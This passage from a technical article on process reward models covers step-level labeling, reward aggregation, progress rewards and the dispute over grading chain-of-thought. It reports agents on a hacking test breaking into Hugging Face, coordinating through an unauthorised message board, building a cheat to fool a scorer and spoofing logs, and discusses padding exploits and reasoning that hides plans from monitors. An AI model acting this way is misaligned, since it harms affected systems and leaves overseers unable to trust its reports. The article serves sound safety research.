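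The definition in *ReCast* also leaves out causes other than the agent's actions, such as the hidden instruction in the refund case. Deleting that message would have prevented the refund too, so a developer who wants to know what to fix should test the inputs as well.

Reruns require a copy of the environment as it was at each step. This is often possible for software tasks in a sealed test system, but a live website may have changed, and a real payment can't be repeated 60 times. A practical compromise is to have an annotator trace the failure backwards and write the correction, and to check the most important cases with reruns in a simulated environment.

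### The records of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attempt to reconstruct what the agents did. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.

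In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents at about 1,200. They ran in separate sandboxes but used a message board that nobody had authorised. At the rate in *TRAIL*, annotating and reviewing one ordinary run per agent would take about 2,300 hours, while three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours in total.

According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. If the investigators had done nothing but read these, they would have had about nine seconds for each and no time for the agents' reasoning or actions, so they must have read selectively. Searching for suspicious words can find the key events in such a collection, but only a random sample can show how common a behaviour was.

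Labeling one run at a time would also miss much of the explanation. Greenblatt reports that the agents developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept it. If one agent copies a cheat from the message board, the origin of its action is in another agent's record. *Who Broke the System?* handles groups of agents by rerunning all of them after the correction, but rerunning 1,200 agents over several days would be very expensive and might not repeat the same events.

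The records of an agent's actions may be false. Greenblatt mentions attempts to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Annotators usually treat a log as a true account and judge only whether the actions were right. If an agent can alter its log, annotators also need records it can't alter. In the flight change, the airline's payment system would show a charge of $150 whatever the agent had written in its log.

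## Turning step labels into a training signal

People can label only a small share of a model's solutions or an agent's runs, so developers train a process reward model (PRM) to score the steps of the rest. The PRM needs to be much more reliable when developers use its scores as rewards to train another model than when they use them to choose among finished outputs.

### How a PRM learns from the labels

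A PRM usually starts as an ordinary language model. Lightman and colleagues had theirs make a prediction after the last token of each step, in the form of a single token for positive, neutral or negative. Training raised the probability of the label that the annotator had chosen. Put as a quantity to minimise, this is

L = −(1/M) · Σ log p(label of step t | problem, steps 1 to t)

where the sum runs over the M steps that have labels. In the class-average solution, the labels stop at the false rewriting in step 7, so seven steps provide targets and the other seven provide none. If the PRM gives "negative" a probability of only 0.1 at step 7, that step adds 2.3 to the sum. At a probability of 0.8, it adds 0.22.

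Predicting labels is a very different task from predicting text, and Lightman and colleagues needed low learning rates, meaning small adjustments to the model, to keep training stable. The finished PRM processes a whole solution once and returns a prediction for each step. It also scores the steps that follow a mistake, although its training data contained no such steps. These scores hardly matter for ranking solutions if the mistake itself gets a low score, but they could matter a lot if each one serves as a reward.

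Nothing in this formula links the score of one step to the score of the next. Gan and colleagues built such a link into the reward model they tested in 2026. For each step, it estimates a break probability α, that the step spoils sound reasoning, and a repair probability β, that it fixes an earlier error. The chance that the reasoning is sound after step t is then

p(t) = p(t−1) · (1 − α) + (1 − p(t−1)) · β

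Suppose this chance is 0.95 and the next step is false, with α at 0.9 and β at 0. The chance falls to 0.095. If the following step corrects the mistake, with α at 0.02 and β at 0.8, the chance rises to 0.82. The value after the last step depends on every earlier estimate, so a label on the final answer can help train them all.

### From step scores to one score

Ranking finished solutions requires a single score for each. The first choice in computing it is whether to count neutral labels as positive or negative. If a PRM gives a remark about calculators a 10% chance of being positive, 88% neutral and 2% negative, the step scores 0.98 when neutral counts as positive and 0.10 when it counts as negative.

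The step scores can then be multiplied, or the lowest can stand for the whole solution. Lightman and colleagues tried all four combinations when choosing among 1,860 solutions to each problem:

| | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The best and worst results differ by four right answers out of 500, so the choice made little difference here. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities, counting neutral steps as positive, which gives the PRM's estimate of the probability that every step is acceptable.

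The product of the step scores is slightly biased against long solutions. Ten steps at 0.98 give 0.82, while thirty give 0.55. A ten-step solution with one doubtful step at 0.7 and the rest at 0.98 scores 0.58, so it ranks above the thirty-step solution, which has no doubtful steps. Using the minimum step score would reverse the order, because the ten-step solution would score 0.70 and the thirty-step solution 0.98.

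Some of this penalty is fair, because a longer solution has more places for an error. It becomes unfair when the PRM gives 0.98 to steps that could hardly be wrong, such as restating the question. Using the minimum step score avoids this problem but treats a solution with five doubtful steps like one with a single doubtful step. Both rules also work poorly for long reasoning, because one low score counts against the solution even if the model later fixes the mistake. For such reasoning, a score like Gan and colleagues' p after the last step makes more sense.

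### Choosing outputs and training on the scores

Best-of-N leaves the generator unchanged, so a mistake by the PRM affects only the answers it picks. Reinforcement learning changes the generator, so whatever the PRM overrates becomes more common in the next round of outputs, where the PRM rewards it again. If a flaw that the PRM overrates appears once in 10,000 attempts, a pool of 1,860 solutions has only a 17% chance of containing it, but reinforcement learning can turn it into the model's usual behaviour.

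Selection alone can expose a weak reward model. On the easiest fifth of the MATH problems, Lightman and colleagues' outcome reward model (ORM) chose slightly worse answers as the pool grew, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it scored highly. The PRM still performed well on the same solutions. That is encouraging, but they never trained the generator on the PRM's scores, so it isn't evidence that the PRM would stay reliable under such training.

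### Empty steps and other exploits

Suppose a solution has ten steps, of which nine score 0.98 and a false one scores 0.2. The model then learns to add twenty safe but empty remarks, each of which scores 0.99. The effect on the reward depends on how the developer combines the scores:

| Rule | Original solution | With 20 empty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9.0 | 28.8 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Product | 0.17 | 0.14 |
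| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Summing the step scores rewards padding, and averaging them lets empty steps offset a false one. Taking the product or the minimum doesn't reward padding, but it could encourage the model to pack more into each step. If a line break marks the end of a step, the model can put ten claims on one line and receive one judgement instead of ten. Annotators and reward models would then find its steps harder to check.

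Treating each step as a separate episode, as Uesato and colleagues did to prevent tampering, doesn't remove the incentive to avoid real attempts either. At every step, the model can choose a harmless remark that scores 0.99 over a real attempt that scores 0.9. Counting neutral steps as positive worked best for ranking, but in reinforcement learning it could reward these remarks.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) observed an extreme case in *Rewarding Progress*. They rewarded a model for each step according to how likely a much stronger model was to solve the problem from there. The trained model learned to rephrase the question repeatedly and never solved it. The stronger model could succeed as easily from a rephrased question as from the original, so each rephrasing earned a high reward.

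### Rewarding progress

Setlur and colleagues' remedy is to reward the change in the chance of success. They estimate this chance with a helper model, which they call the prover:

progress of step t = Q(t) − Q(t−1)

Here Q(t) is the share of the helper's attempts that succeed when it continues from step t. If the helper solves the problem 90% of the time both before and after a rephrasing, the rephrasing gets a reward of zero. If the false rewriting in the class-average solution lowered the helper's success rate from 95% to 75%, its reward would be −0.20. Over a whole solution, the progress rewards add up to the last value of Q minus the first, so padding doesn't increase the total. The developer multiplies this total by a weight and adds it to the ordinary reward for a right answer.

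The choice of helper matters. A model's own progress adds no new information, because standard reinforcement learning already accounts for it. A very strong helper succeeds from almost any step and a very weak one fails from all of them, so neither one's results distinguish good steps from bad ones.

One kind of helper makes K attempts with the original model and succeeds if any of them does. If the original model has a chance p, the helper has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose p is 30% after a good step and 10% after a bad one:

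| Attempts (K) | Success after good step | Success after bad step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| 4 | 76% | 34% | 42 points |
| 32 | almost 100% | 97% | 3 points |

This fits what Setlur and colleagues found when they used progress scores to guide a search through possible next steps. With their smallest model, a helper given four attempts did better than one given two or 32.

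The reinforcement learning experiments used versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, trained on MATH problems. Progress rewards led to accuracy more than 7% higher than outcome rewards alone, and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth as much data. A fixed 2-billion-parameter helper worked best for both models, although both soon outperformed it.

Setlur and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to exploration. Unlike an outcome reward, a progress reward can encourage a useful first step even if the model makes a mistake later, so the model learns more ways to begin. Given 64 or more attempts at each problem, the smaller model was less likely to find a right answer after training only on outcomes than before reinforcement learning. Training on progress did not cause this drop.

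The labels in this study came from rollouts rather than people, and they measure whether a step is useful, not whether it is true. The claim that there are two days in a day would score about zero if it left the helper's chances of success unchanged. Setlur and colleagues accept this deliberately, arguing that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find an answer, so a process reward shouldn't mainly judge correctness. That is reasonable if only the answer matters, but it gives up much of what made process supervision attractive for safety.

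Human labels could support a rough version of the same idea. In PRM800K, a positive step advances the solution and a neutral one does not, so a developer could give neutral steps a reward of zero. Repeated remarks about calculators would then add nothing to the model's reward. However, an annotator's view of progress may differ from what helps the model.

### Where step rewards have helped

Setlur and colleagues report that earlier PRMs trained on automatic labels had improved reinforcement learning by only 1–2% over ORMs. Their own gains were much larger, but came from small 2024 models and a single set of mathematics problems. A few months later, R1-Zero made much bigger gains without step rewards.

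In 2026, Gan and colleagues reported that their reward model beat an existing PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, by 2.1% on average in reinforcement learning. This figure compares two reward models, so it doesn't show how much either adds to a simple check of the final answer.

Gan and colleagues describe two other methods, which limit what the PRM can do. PURE (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) bases a step's credit on the lowest score among later steps instead of the sum of their scores, which removes the reward for padding. VeriGate (Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) uses step-level feedback only when outcome rewards can't distinguish between the attempts in a group.

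VeriGate's rule is probably the best guide to when to use step rewards. When some attempts succeed and others fail, an automatic answer check can already tell them apart without error, and a PRM adds its own mistakes to that signal. When every attempt fails, the answer check provides no signal, so even an imperfect PRM may help, though there is little evidence for this yet.

### The dispute over training on written reasoning

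Rewarding steps means rewarding the text of a model's reasoning, and researchers disagree about whether developers should do this. Lightman and colleagues saw it as an advantage because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse.

Critics want to keep the reasoning as evidence of what the model is doing. If the reasoning includes a plan to cheat, a monitor can raise an alarm, but penalising such sentences may remove them without removing the plan. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that rewards for final outputs shape the reasoning, also called a chain of thought (CoT), only indirectly. The reasoning may therefore still contain information that the model has learned to keep out of its outputs, such as an intention to misbehave.

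In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor was much better at catching cheating when it could read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI later reported in *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* that reinforcement learning at current scales did not seem to make reasoning much less useful to monitors. That result concerns reinforcement learning in general, so it doesn't establish what happens when the reward depends on the reasoning.

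Some evidence on that question comes from cases of accidental grading. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that automated graders had seen the reasoning of several models during reinforcement learning (RL), though not GPT-5.5's. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure on the reasoning would make it less informative, and it kept its policy of trying not to grade reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with the analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

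Anthropic has had similar accidents. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of reasoning chains to the reward function and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Such accidents happen easily, but they are a poor guide to deliberate process supervision, because a PRM that scored every line of the reasoning would presumably put far more pressure on the text.

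In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. This is meant to keep models from learning to evade monitors. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not stop monitors from reading the reasoning of a model in use.

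The two positions conflict less if the hidden reasoning and the final solution are separate texts. The GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K were both the model's working and its answer to the reader. A reasoning model usually writes a long hidden chain of reasoning, then a solution for the user. A developer can reward the steps of that solution without rewarding or penalizing the hidden chain.

The same separation works for agents. In *ToolComp*, annotators judged each step's thought, choice of tool and tool input separately. A developer who wanted to protect the reasoning could train on the tool and input labels and use the thought labels only for evaluation. The separation must also cover indirect training. If a PRM selects the runs whose hidden reasoning it scores highest, and the model is trained to imitate them, the PRM's scores still shape the reasoning.

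This compromise has limits. Training on the visible solution might still change the hidden reasoning, because the same network writes both. A sound solution also doesn't show how the model found it, which matters if the developer wants to know whether an agent was trying to cheat.

### Checks before relying on the trained model

A PRM can match old labels well on average and still be unreliable on the outputs it will select or reward most. In an example from Lightman and colleagues, a problem about two dog walkers' pay leads to an equation for x. The solution subtracts the same 12x twice and gets x = 2 instead of 5, but their PRM accepted it. Such errors collect among the highest-scored outputs, because choosing outputs by PRM score tends to pick those the PRM overrates.

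A developer should therefore have people label a fresh sample of those outputs without seeing the scores. Suppose the PRM gives 200 top-ranked solutions an average score of 0.95, which predicts about ten flawed ones, but annotators find 40. The true error rate is then about 20% (±5.5 points), roughly four times what the PRM predicts. Checking only the final answers would miss solutions like the one about face masks.

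The developer should repeat this check during reinforcement learning, because the model's outputs change with each round. If the PRM's scores keep rising while the annotators' ratings stay level or fall, the model is probably exploiting the reward, and the developer should stop training or collect new labels. The number of steps per solution and the share of neutral steps are easy to track, and a rise in either can indicate padding.

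The PRM also needs testing on solutions from the model it will score. Lightman and colleagues used one fixed generator for all their large-scale solutions, including those to the new exam questions, so their results don't show how well the PRM handles another model's writing. A newer model may make subtler mistakes, backtrack more often or divide its work into steps differently. Labelling a few hundred randomly chosen solutions from that model would show how often the PRM misses errors and how often it rejects sound steps.

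A PRM should be tested separately in each new subject. On the exam questions, the PRM beat a majority vote by about 20 percentage points in competition mathematics, but only by 8 in chemistry and 4 in physics. Together, the chemistry and physics leads amount to seven questions out of 105. The ORM did worse than the vote in both sciences, although it had beaten the vote on MATH. A developer who wants to use a mathematics PRM for chemistry should first have chemists label some of its highest-scored solutions, and compare its choices with a majority vote.
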